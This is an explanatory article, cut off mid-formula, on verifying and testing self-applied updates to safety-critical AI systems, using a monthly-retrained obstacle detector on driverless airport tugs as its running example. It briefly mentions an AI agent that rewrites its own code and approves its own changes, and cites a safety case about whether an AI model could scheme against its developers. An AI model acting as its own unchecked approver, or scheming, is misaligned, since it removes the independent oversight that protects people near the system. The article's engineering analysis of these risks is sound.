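# Verifying and testing software updates in safety-critical AI systems that update themselves

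## What a self-applied update is and what has to be shown before it runs

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include an airliner's flight controls, an insulin pump and a car's brakes. Aviation uses the term more narrowly. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on showing that aircraft systems are safe, defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure when the aircraft needs it would be catastrophic. Some safety-critical systems now contain machine-learned parts, which engineers train on examples instead of programming line by line.

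A self-applied update is a change to a system's software, model or parameters that the system itself fetches or generates, checks and installs, with little or no human action each time. People traditionally chose, tested and installed each change to a safety-critical AI system. Each update produces a new release, which is one identified version of the software and model together with the evidence that supports it. The checker is the test program, second model, monitor or person that decides whether the release is acceptable.

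Never updating a system avoids bad updates but can also be dangerous, because the system will meet things it wasn't trained on. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes many safety-critical systems as working in "open worlds", where unfamiliar vehicles, objects or diseases turn up even within the conditions the designers planned for. The academies conclude that such systems need an outer loop, in which engineers detect what is new, collect data on it and retrain. They also find that current machine-learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because the statistical assumptions behind them discount rare events. An operator who retrains every month therefore helps the system handle what is new, but the retrained component still has this weakness with rare events.

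### Who makes the change and who checks it

Self-applied updates come about in four ways. The most familiar is a manufacturer's update that installs itself. The manufacturer's engineers write and test the change, and the product downloads it, confirms that it is genuine and fits the hardware, and switches over. A typical case is a car that installs new brake-control software overnight. Car makers already send updates over the air to vehicles on public roads, and type-approval rules in Europe and Japan cover how they do it.

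In central retraining, the maker collects recordings from products in service, trains a new model on its own computers and sends every product the same frozen copy. The maker also checks the model centrally, though a program may do most of the checking. For example, the maker of software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might retrain it on scans from the hospitals that use it. Medical-device regulators can allow a limited form of this by authorising a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes the maker may later make and how it will test each one.

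On-site retraining takes place inside the product, making it an adaptive system, which is one whose learned model keeps changing in service. A bedside monitor, for example, might keep adjusting its alarm model to its ward. After a few weeks, no two monitors run the same model, and test results from one no longer apply to the others. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems that run on learned models, urges particular care with such adaptation because field data may improve performance while weakening limits that earlier tests had confirmed. Regulated use appears to be rare or nonexistent, and draft aviation standards leave out adaptive systems entirely.

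Finally, an AI system may rewrite its own code. Retraining changes the numbers inside a model, whereas a code rewrite can change the route planner, the speed limits or even the test program. For example, a fleet-management agent might detect that its route planning is slow, rewrite the planner, run some tests and install the result. There is no well-known case of a regulator approving such a system for a safety-critical function, so for now this kind of update is confined to research and software with less at stake.

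The most important factor for safety is how independent the checker of a change is from its author. Engineers who write brake software normally have colleagues who test it. An agent that rewrites its own planner may be both author and checker, so it can approve its own mistakes for the same reasons it made them.

### What "showing" means

Engineers show that a system is fit to run through verification, which determines whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which determines whether the specification is right for the use. The National Academies describe this as the difference between building the system correctly and building the right system.

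Suppose the specification for a driverless vehicle at an airport requires it to detect a standing adult at 20 metres, by day and by night. Testers can verify that by counting detections and misses. But people who load aircraft also kneel, crouch beside wheels and lean into containers. A vehicle could meet its specification and still run into a worker in one of these positions, and further verification would not reveal the problem because it only checks the vehicle against the specification.

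Machine learning blurs this division. Someone writes down the specification for a conventional component, but the National Academies describe a learned component's training examples as its specification. That specification, they note, always has gaps, because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser reading. New training data therefore amount to a new specification, so a system that is retrained monthly may have to be validated again even if no written requirement has changed.

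The results of both kinds of work go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The academies give the example of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that requires the maker to support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, which uses the near-synonym "assurance case", recommends that the top claim identify the exact model version and the tasks, surroundings and equipment it covers. A safety case written for one version therefore does not yet cover the next. The survey adds that a claim can stop being valid without any visible failure, for instance after someone recalibrates a sensor or the vehicle takes on a new kind of load.

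Specialists differ somewhat on how well these safety processes work for learned components. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that autonomy does not undermine existing safety processes, but that engineers must supplement them, especially where perception and decision-making use machine learning. The National Academies want to change the standard engineering sequence itself, the "V-model", which runs from requirements down to implementation and back up through verification and validation. Neither group proposes dropping the safety case.

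### How rare a failure has to be

No engineer can show that a system will never fail. Aviation is more explicit than most fields about how rare a failure must be, and it sets the permitted frequency according to the failure's worst effect. The FAA first attached numbers to these classes of severity in 1982.

| Class of failure | Worst effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
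|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the last figure, one in a billion hours, to an overall objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. Because the 100 is a round assumption, the resulting figure is as much a convention as a measurement.

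Nobody can observe a rate of one failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years, by testing one aircraft. Engineers calculate it instead, mostly from combinations of failures. If two independent parts each fail about once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour roughly once in a billion hours. This calculation holds only if the parts are independent. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic. The same reasoning applies to a system and its checker.

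Software does not fit this arithmetic well. A pump wears out at some rate, but a programming mistake is present from installation and has an effect only under certain conditions. The FAA therefore separates errors (mistakes in requirements, design or implementation) from failures. Simple systems can be tested exhaustively for errors, but complex ones have too many possible states, so the FAA accepts disciplined development and checking instead. The required rigour depends on the system's assurance level, which is set by the worst effect a failure could have. A learned obstacle detector does not fit neatly into either category. Its mistakes come from development, as a programmer's do, but testers can measure how often it makes them, and that rate is far above one in a billion.

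### The airport tug and its monthly cycle

A tug, or towing tractor, pulls carts and containers of baggage or cargo between terminals and aircraft. The Straits Times' *Changi Airport deploys AVs as driverless baggage tractors between T1 and T4* (2026) describes two driverless tractors that entered service in Singapore in January 2026, towing up to 10 tonnes of baggage on a 7 km route. Changi has about 600 conventional tractors and plans to have 24 driverless ones by 2027.

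Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) announced in December 2025 that driverless tractors had gone into operation at Tokyo's Haneda and Narita airports (*空港制限区域内における搬送用車両の自動運転レベル４が実用化！*, 2025). They run at "Level 4", where the system does all the driving under specified conditions, with nobody at the wheel. TravelWires' *JAL introduces driverless cargo towing at Fukuoka Airport* (2026) gives 26 October 2026 as the starting date at a third airport. The sensors on such vehicles include laser scanners (LiDAR). The tractors that ANA (2019) tested used these to detect objects in their path, and found their own position by satellite navigation and by matching the pattern of the road surface.

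An imaginary fleet of 1,000 such tugs, far larger than any of these, uses an obstacle detector that the operator retrains centrally every month. The detector is a learned model that picks out people, vehicles and loose objects from the sensor readings. It does not change between releases. Each tug downloads and installs the new release by itself, with no technician present.

Each month begins with the tugs uploading recordings from the airports where they work. People or programs label the recordings by drawing a box round each object and naming it. The recordings have to cover what the tugs will meet next month, and the labels have to be right, because a missing or misplaced box trains the model on an error. Gaps in the recordings are harder to notice when an airport brings in something new, such as an unusually low baggage loader. The National Academies explain that learned models tend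 to represent only the features their training task required. The old detector may therefore not register the loader as new, and recordings of it may never be picked out for labelling.

The next step is retraining, after which the operator has to find out what changed besides the intended behaviour. Training usually minimises the average error, which can mean reducing accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones. The model can also learn to rely on accidental patterns in the data. The academies cite a model for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Similarly, a detector retrained on a sunny month's recordings might come to depend on shadows.

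The operator then tests the new model on a held-out test set, which contains labelled cases kept out of training and used only to judge releases. The operator checks whether the release meets its specification in each situation, including at night and in rain, as well as on average, and whether it has lost anything the old release could do. The average alone can hide a loss, because ten thousand easy cases of carts in daylight will outweigh a handful of cases of crouching loaders.

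Approval is a separate step from testing, although it can look like part of the test when a program simply compares scores with fixed thresholds. Approval means deciding whether the evidence is strong enough given the harm a mistake could do, and whether the checker is independent enough for anyone to rely on its verdict. The National Academies say the team that verifies and validates a system should be separate from the teams that write its requirements and build it, and should collect its own data. In a self-applied update, the only human judgement may be the choice of thresholds, which somebody may have made months earlier for a different model.

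If the release passes, each tug downloads and installs it. It then has to be shown that the tug is running exactly the release that passed, that its equipment is like the equipment in the test, and that it switched over at a safe moment. Among 1,000 tugs, some will have a replacement laser scanner or a misaligned camera. A tug can safely restart its detector while parked on its charger, but not while crossing a taxi lane.

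Once the release is in service, the operator monitors it and needs to notice any fault in time to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for each monitored item to have a threshold, a response with a deadline, and a named authority to resolve the event. According to The Straits Times, one remote operator at Changi watches two tugs and receives an alert when something blocks a tug's path. The alert depends on the tug detecting the obstacle, so if its detector misses a person, the operator may receive no alert.

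At the end of the month the operator keeps the new release or returns to the earlier one, which is known as rollback. The decision depends on the evidence for the new release and on whether the old one is still safe to use. The old detector, for example, may never have learned to recognise the low baggage loader that now stands at every gate. A month without incidents is only weak evidence for the new release. The Changi tugs had covered some 20,000 km without a safety incident by January 2026, which is encouraging, but according to the embodied-intelligence survey, a lack of recorded harm can also reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck.

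A month without a fatal accident is weak evidence that a release is safe. If each of the 1,000 tugs runs ten hours a day, the fleet logs 300,000 hours in a 30-day month. The aviation scale does not bind ground vehicles, but as a yardstick, it would class the death of one ramp worker as hazardous and limit such events to one in 10 million hours. A fleet exactly at that limit would have such an accident about once in 33 months. A release ten times worse would still get through most months without one, and after a month the next release would be ready to install.

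## Deciding which earlier evidence an update invalidates

When a new monthly release is ready, the tug operator already has evidence about the previous one, including brake tests, detector test results and the safety case based on them. Repeating all of that work every month would be slow and costly, but reusing all of it would mean trusting a new model because of tests on an old one. Engineers therefore use change impact analysis to identify which requirements, hazards and earlier evidence a change affects, and to decide what to repeat and what to keep.

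### From a list of changes to a list of tests

The analysis starts with a complete list of what changed: code, weights (the numbers inside a learned model that training adjusts), training data, thresholds, sensors and operating conditions. A program can compare two releases file by file and find every difference in code or weights, but it won't find changes outside the files. For example, the people who label recordings may have new instructions about workers sitting in parked vehicles, or the tugs may have started work at an airport with snow. Small changes to settings also belong on the list. A detector typically gives each possible object a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 so that the tugs stop braking for shadows may also make the detector report fewer real people.

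Engineers then trace each change to the requirements and hazards it affects. They can do this only if they have kept records that link each hazard to the requirements that control it, each requirement to the parts that carry it out, and each part to its tests. On the tug, the hazard of hitting a ramp worker is linked to a requirement to stop in time, which depends on the detector, the route planner and the brakes. Engineers would therefore trace new code for releasing the brakes to this hazard, but normally not new code for drawing the battery symbol on the operator's screen.

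The last step is to sort the evidence into three groups. Some is still valid because nothing it depends on has changed. Some comes from tests that are still suitable, but engineers must rerun them on the new release. Engineers must replace the rest with results from new tests because the old tests no longer represent the system, as when a new camera produces images unlike any in the test set.

In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers of medical devices to do regression analysis and testing after even a small software change, because a local change to complex software can affect the whole system. In regression analysis, engineers review specifications, source code and test plans to identify the regression tests they need. They then rerun tests that the software passed before and compare the new results with the old ones to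 detect side effects of the change. A maker that hasn't archived its earlier test cases and results will pay much more to revalidate.

Larger changes should get more retesting. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests running targeted regression tests for minor changes and re-evaluating the whole system when a change affects the machine's body, its core behaviour or the hazards people face. Regulators have their own legal classes of change, which determine when a maker needs new approval.

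FDA recall data show that changing medical-device software after its release can introduce serious defects. The agency analysed 3,140 medical-device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those 242 cases (79%), the maker introduced the defect when it changed the software after first production and distribution. These figures are about three decades old, and few devices contained learned models then. The FDA has since added to the guidance a notice about quality rules that took effect in February 2026, but it did not update the figures and does not appear to have published a newer count with the same split. The figures also can't be used to estimate the risk of any single change, because the FDA did not count the changes that caused no recall.

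### Why the method weakens for learned models

Impact analysis suits conventional code because software tools can list which parts of a program use which others. If the route planner's code and inputs have not changed, it should normally produce the same outputs, so engineers can skip many of its tests. Deciding which tests to skip still takes judgement, because parts of a program share memory and processor time. A new logging routine that keeps the processor busy could delay a braking command even if the braking code has not changed.

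Retraining can change every weight in a model at once. If the operator adds 5,000 training images of the new low baggage loader, the adjustments that help the detector with loaders may make it worse at finding people in the dark. Nearly every weight would change, and engineers could tell little about which behaviour had changed by comparing the old and new values. They therefore can't point to an unchanged part of the detector and skip its tests.

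Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) summed up this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the typical values of one input shift, a model may start to use all its other inputs differently. The same can happen when engineers add an input, alter a training setting or change how they select data. The engineers were writing from experience with live systems and did not measure how often a change does harm, so the phrase is a warning rather than a law. It is still a sensible default for safety work, where anyone who wants to skip a test should have to justify it.

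The effects can also spread beyond the model. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has adapted to a badly calibrated input and then performs worse when someone corrects that input without notice. Suppose the tug's old detector places people half a metre closer than they are, and engineers have set the planner's stopping distance to compensate. A more accurate detector would make the tug stop half a metre nearer to people, even though the planner's code is the same.

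Clear interfaces can limit this spread. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing a contract for each learned component. The contract lists the conditions the component needs, such as sensor quality and weather, and the properties its outputs should have. For the tug, it might require the detector to place people within 20 centimetres of their true position. The operator could then keep many of the planner's tests as long as each new detector met the contract. The half-metre error would have counted as a fault from the start. Zheng and colleagues also want engineers to revise the contract as the model, its training data and its operating conditions change. Their paper is a research agenda, though, and such contracts guarantee nothing on their own, since a property that nobody wrote down can still change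 unnoticed.

A more mathematical approach restricts the retraining. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes how to calculate a region of weight values within which a model provably keeps a stated property. If retraining would take the weights outside the region, the method moves them back into it, so the earlier proof also covers the new version. If the model must keep its performance on several tasks, its weights must stay where the regions for all those tasks overlap. A small region leaves little room to learn, and a region containing only the old weights allows no update. The proof also covers only what someone has stated mathematically. "Detects a worker leaning into a container" is hard to state in that form, so a tug operator would still need to test the detector on real cases.

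### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case covers one version of a system. For the next version, developers can keep the parts that still apply and add a claim about the difference. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a pattern in which the top claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. To support this claim, the developer shows that the update followed an agreed change procedure and that safety tests found no statistically significant decline in the new version. The developer also keeps safety indicators measured in service within limits fixed beforehand, and records who approved the revised case. Each piece of evidence is dated and linked to the version it came from.

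The comparison in this pattern needs care because a small test can miss a real loss in performance. A claim that compares one version with another also inherits any weakness in the earlier case. If the March detector misses crouching workers, an April detector that is no worse may miss them too.

Evidence needs an expiry condition as well as a date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly recommends that a working safety case state the model version and setting for which it holds, and list the events that reopen it, such as a model update or a wider use. The case under review concerned whether an AI model was able to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. For the tug, the brake results might hold until someone changes the brakes, the tyres or the maximum load, while the detector's results would expire at every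 retraining.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, describe in more detail how to track which claims still hold. They link each claim to its evidence and to an estimate of the cost of redoing that evidence. After a change, an impact analysis would mark each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. Engineers would then weigh cost against importance for safety to decide which invalid and uncertain claims to repair first, and choose whether to use proof, simulation or manual review. After a learned detector is retrained, most claims about it would probably be uncertain, so the labels would save little work on the detector and more on the rest of the vehicle.

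*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) deals with families of products that share some parts and differ in others. A tug fleet becomes such a family once some vehicles have different cameras. The paper describes an earlier method by Kokaly and colleagues that follows links between a model of the system and its safety case, and marks each element for reuse, rechecking or revision. Following links can raise false alarms, which another method relies on people to remove. Abeywickrama and colleagues also report that impact analyses tend to be too pessimistic and that safety cases are still largely maintained by hand. Rechecking too much is safer than rechecking too little, but it is a serious burden for an operator who has to repeat the work every month.

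None of these proposals has had a demanding trial on a learned system that is updated regularly. Lee and colleagues tested their approach on a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of two people assessing bids for contracts. They compared this arrangement with the all-human one and used a different pattern from the one for updates. Abeywickrama and colleagues used the example of a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and slows or stops as radiation rises. When an engineer edits a stated property, their software reruns a mathematical check, then rewrites the matching part of the safety case. They left automated impact analysis and learned components to future work. Their separate check of the robot's safety controller covered only 209 states, whereas a camera-based detector has too many possible inputs to list.

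The wider literature has the same gap. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how developers apply principles such as safety and accountability in working machine-learning systems. Many proposed ways to trace versions and collect evidence, but fewer tested them in realistic use. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models that predict how their surroundings will behave, found little direct evidence on automatic recertification after continuous updates.

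### One month of new data, then a new camera

Suppose the March release of the tug's detector differs from February's only because the operator has trained it on new recordings, including some of the low baggage loader. In April the operator fits a new type of camera to 200 of the 1,000 tugs and retrains the detector to work with both types. The April release needs much more new evidence than the March release, even if the retraining takes no longer.

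| Evidence | March: new recordings only | April: new camera on 200 tugs |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance with a full load | Stands | Stands |
| Hazards and requirements | Review for the new loader | Review for glare, dirt and loss of picture |
| Training recordings and labels | Check the new ones | Collect and label images from the new camera |
| Detector results on the held-out test set | Rerun every test and add cases of the loader | Rerun for the old camera; build a new test set for the new one |
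| Camera position and calibration | Stands, subject to routine checks | Make anew for the 200 tugs |
| Delay between image and detection | Rerun a short check | Measure anew |
| Planner's response to detections | Rerun selected tests if the detector meets its contract | Rerun in full with the new camera |
| Track tests with dummy workers | Rerun selected tests and add the loader | Make anew by day, at night and in rain |
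| Fitness of the earlier release for rollback | Confirm that it is still safe to use | Make anew, because it has never run on the new camera |

The braking evidence remains valid in both months, but only as evidence about the brakes. The tug's total stopping distance also includes the distance it covers before the detector reports an obstacle. At 15 km/h, an extra tenth of a second of delay in the new camera would add about 40 centimetres. Engineers would have missed this increase if they had kept the old total because the brakes were the same.

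After April, the operator also has a fleet with two types of camera. It needs separate results for each, since the 800 tugs with the old type would dominate a combined average. The number of hardware combinations grows quickly, and two types of camera with three types of laser scanner would make six versions of the vehicle to consider. Testers can also run the March detector on images from both cameras to separate the effect of the new camera from that of the retraining.

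When a system updates itself, nobody may be available to fill in such a table each month, so people have to turn it into rules beforehand. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) does this for AI systems that analyse data, sorting changes into six kinds and stating what evidence each needs before deployment. Adding a check that can only veto a finding needs no new evidence, because it can't increase the rate of false findings. This reasoning only partly applies to the tug. An extra check that can only stop the tug won't make it drive into someone it would otherwise have avoided, but it could leave the tug standing in a taxi lane, in the path of an aircraft.

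Such rules also fail if the list of changes is wrong. The camera's manufacturer might release new internal software that sharpens the picture, while the operator's records list only a month of new data. Sculley and colleagues warn that an input may belong to another team, which may change it at any time. The operator can reduce this risk by making each tug report the exact version of every sensor and its software before installing a release, and by blocking installation on any untested combination.

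## Comparing the new version with the old one

Once the operator has rerun the detector's tests, engineers can compare the new release's results with the old one's. They need to compare the results scene by scene as well as the average error rates, because the new release can do worse on some scenes even when its average is no worse.

### Repairs and negative flips

Suppose the operator runs both detectors on the same 10,000 labelled scenes. The old one gets 200 wrong and the new one gets 150 wrong, so the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. Sorting the scenes by which detector was right gives more detail.

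| | New detector right | New detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old detector right** | 9,740 | 60 |
| **Old detector wrong** | 110 | 90 |

The new detector fixes 110 of the old version's errors but introduces 60 negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two sets of right-or-wrong results on the same cases, shows whether luck could explain the improvement. It leaves out the 9,830 scenes on which both detectors were right or both were wrong. If the detectors were equally good, the other 170 scenes would split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

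(110 − 60)² / (110 + 60) = 2,500 / 170 ≈ 14.7

Two equally good detectors would produce a value above 3.84 in 5% of comparisons, and a value of 14.7 or higher in about one comparison in 8,000. The new detector therefore almost certainly makes fewer errors on scenes like these.

However, the test gives every scene the same weight, so a false alarm over a puddle counts as much as a missed person. Engineers still have to sort the 60 flips by hazard. They might find that 45 are false alarms, which make a tug stop for no reason, 6 are missed bags and 9 are missed workers who were crouching. Those nine could justify rejecting the release, even though it is better on average.

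Statistical tests are less useful for such small groups. Suppose the test set has 120 scenes with crouching workers, and the new detector corrects 2 old misses there but adds the 9 flips, so its misses rise from 4 to 11. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2, in either direction, would occur about 6.5% of the time. The decline is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even though misses have nearly tripled. Engineers should check the nine recordings for a common cause, such as dusk or a dirty lens, without waiting for a significant result.

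This review also depends on correct labels. If the people or programs that label the scenes overlook the same crouching workers that the detector misses, those misses will count as correct results.

### Why retraining produces new errors

Negative flips occur even when nothing about the task has changed. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured them on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both copies labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would add errors on 5.2% of all test images without improving accuracy.

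More training data did not prevent negative flips either. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images in each category, the error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, but about 4% of the test images went from right to wrong. Starting the new model from the old model's weights, a natural choice for monthly retraining, still left negative flips. The models tended to have low confidence on the flipped images, but they also had low confidence on many others, so engineers can't find the flips from confidence alone.

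Yan and colleagues' main remedy was focal distillation, which penalizes the new model during training when its outputs differ from the old model's. The penalty is six times as heavy on images that the old model got right, so training pushes the new model harder to keep the old one's correct answers than to keep its mistakes. In a test with two training runs of the same network, this cut the flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks, for both the old and the new version, cut the flip rate further, to 1.7%. That takes about 16 times the computing, which could be too much for a vehicle that has to react within a fraction of a second.

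Focal distillation helped much less when the new model had to learn new categories. Going from 500 to 1,000 categories caused flips on 8.1% of the images from the original 500 categories, and focal distillation reduced this only to 7.1%. The tug operator could have the same problem when adding the low baggage loader as a new type of object.

These experiments used networks that are now old, but research on the problem continues. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) aims to reduce flips by preserving, during training, the margin by which the correct answer's score exceeds the others. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) adds that an update can make a model less robust. A new detector might recognise a worker in ordinary images as reliably as the old one, but fail on a slightly and deliberately altered image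 that the old one would have classified correctly. A test set of ordinary images would not reveal this.

Such methods reduce the number of flips that engineers have to review, but don't replace the review. Focal distillation gives equal weight to all the images that the old model got right, but for the tug, engineers would probably want to give more weight to scenes with people in them.

### Showing that a release is no worse

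Some updates are meant to make a system faster or able to recognise a new vehicle, rather than more accurate. The operator then only needs to know that the new release has not become worse at anything else. The new detector would have passed the test on the scenes with crouching workers if the test had looked only for a statistically significant decline, as in the safety-case pattern of Lee and colleagues.

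Medical researchers use non-inferiority testing to compare a new drug with an established one. Applied to updates, it requires the operator to show that the new version is not unacceptably worse than the old one, rather than assume so until a test shows otherwise. Before the test, the operator sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss of performance. After the test, the operator calculates a confidence interval for the difference in performance, a range calculated so that it would contain the true difference in, say, 95% of such tests. The new version passes only if the worst value in the range is within the margin.

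In the 10,000-scene example, accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.76 points. The release would easily pass with a margin of 0.5 points. The 120 scenes with crouching workers are far too few for that margin. Even if the new detector made no new errors on them, its true rate of new errors could still be as high as about 2.5%. A test set can't measure failures that are much rarer.

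The operator needs a separate margin for each hazard, based on the harm it could cause. Half a point may be acceptable for false alarms but not for failures to detect people. The choice of comparator also matters. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare an AI system with people or software that nobody has formally certified.

### How small losses add up

Suppose the operator compares each release with the one before it and allows a loss of 0.5 percentage points. After ten updates, the detector could have lost 5 points even though every release passed. If it started with 98% accuracy, it would now have 93%, and err on 700 of the 10,000 scenes instead of 200. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this gradual decline "bio-creep". If the operator compared every release with the original instead, the total loss could not exceed 0.5 points unless a test gave a wrong result.

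Tests sometimes give wrong results, and frequent updates make it more likely that an unacceptable one will pass. If 20 updates are all unacceptable and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only 5 of the 20 were unacceptable, the chance would be about 23%, which is still high for a detector that is supposed to keep tugs from hitting people. The bad release may then become the version that the next update is compared with.

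*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) used simulations to compare policies for approving updates automatically. The simulated software decided whether patients had a disease. At each step, the manufacturer proposed a new model, and the policy approved or rejected it using newly collected patient data. The two performance measures were sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detected, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. A new model was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 percentage points on either measure and gained on at least one.

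One policy never updated the model and another approved every proposal, so neither needed testing. Two others tested each proposal against a single model, either the latest approved one or the original. The remaining two required each proposal to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far, and also had an error budget. The simpler of these two limited the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 steps to 0.2. Each test used part of this budget, and that part became available again once the test was more than 15 steps old. The other policy gained extra budget whenever a model proved better than the previous benchmark.

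Feng and colleagues ran each scenario 50 times. The table gives average sensitivity for three of the scenarios. Specificity results were similar in the first two. The two error-budget policies gave almost identical results, so the table includes only the simpler one.

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse: final sensitivity | Proposals improve, then go up and down: final sensitivity | Same model retrained on growing data: average over the run |
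|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Almost no better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original model | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with every approved model, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first scenario, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Every proposal was acceptable compared with the one before, but after two steps both measures had fallen. When proposals were compared only with the latest approved model, sensitivity fell by about 7 points, a simple example of bio-creep.

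The second scenario shows the weakness of always comparing with the original. Once the models had become much better than the original, almost any proposal could pass, including ones much worse than the model in use. The policy limits how much worse than the original the software can become, but allows it to lose all its later improvements. A tug operator who compares each detector with both the original and the best later releases would avoid both problems.

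In the third scenario, all the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but the stricter ones took longer to approve improvements, so patients had a worse model in the meantime. Never updating was by far the worst choice there.

None of these policies works well when conditions keep changing. In another scenario, each proposal was worse than the model in use on average but better at certain times. The simpler error-budget policy approved some of these proposals when they looked good. Its average sensitivity over the run was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the error-rate guarantees of such policies hold only if the data follow the same distribution throughout. Airports don't meet this condition because weather, traffic and equipment vary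 from month to month.

Feng and colleagues found that no automatic policy could keep errors under control indefinitely without greatly delaying good updates. They suggest having experts thoroughly review the system every couple of years and letting an automatic policy handle the updates in between. Their evidence comes from simulations, so it shows how the policies can fail but not how often real manufacturers propose bad updates.

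### How a test set wears out

These calculations assume that the test cases have not influenced the model. That is true when an operator first uses a held-out test set, but less so with every reuse. Engineers see which release scored well, keep the settings that produced it and build the next release from there. Even if they never train on the test cases, their choices gradually fit the model to them.

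Choosing the best of several candidates has the same effect. If 20 equally good detectors would each err on 1.5% of scenes in the long run, their error counts on one set of 10,000 scenes would vary around 150 by chance, typically by about 12. If the detectors' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would make only about 127, and its apparent advantage would disappear on new scenes. Real candidates usually err on many of the same scenes, so the effect would be smaller. Self-applied updates make such selection easy, because a program can train and test 20 candidates overnight and install the first one that passes.

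The simplest remedy is to test on fresh data. The tugs record new scenes every month, so the operator can label some of them, use them once as a test and then add them to the training set. Both detectors have to run on the same fresh scenes, because one month may be harder than another. This works less well for rare cases. The operator may collect only a few recordings of crouching workers each month, and will then have to reuse the old ones.

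When reusing test data is unavoidable, the operator can limit what the developers learn from each test. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) examines the case in which they learn only whether a release passed. The possible sequences of passes and failures then form a tree, and a statistician can divide the permitted error among its branches. Even twenty pass-or-fail tests have about a million possible sequences of results, so dividing the error equally would make each test extremely strict. The paper's procedures rely on successive versions of a model tending to be similar and therefore having similar test results.

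Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The developer can get test scores only through their algorithm, Thresholdout, which compares the model's result on the training data with its result on the test set. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the test cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test result with random noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering requests.

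The noise limits how much any answer can depend on a single test case. Dwork and colleagues bound this dependence by 2B/(σn), where B is the budget, σ is the amount of noise and n is the number of test cases. Doubling the number of cases therefore allows twice as many answers that use up the budget, for the same protection. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) reports that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the test set. This limit seems ample for an operator with one release a month, though noise can hide a half-point difference, particularly in a small group of scenes. The method also can't prevent a test set from going out of date when an airport introduces new equipment.

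### An acceptance rule that a system can apply to itself

When no engineer is present for an update, a program needs a complete rule for accepting or rejecting it. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, describe a family of learning algorithms with such a rule built in. They call them "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The designer chooses a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, that is zero or less when the behaviour is acceptable, and a permitted chance of error, δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

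Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

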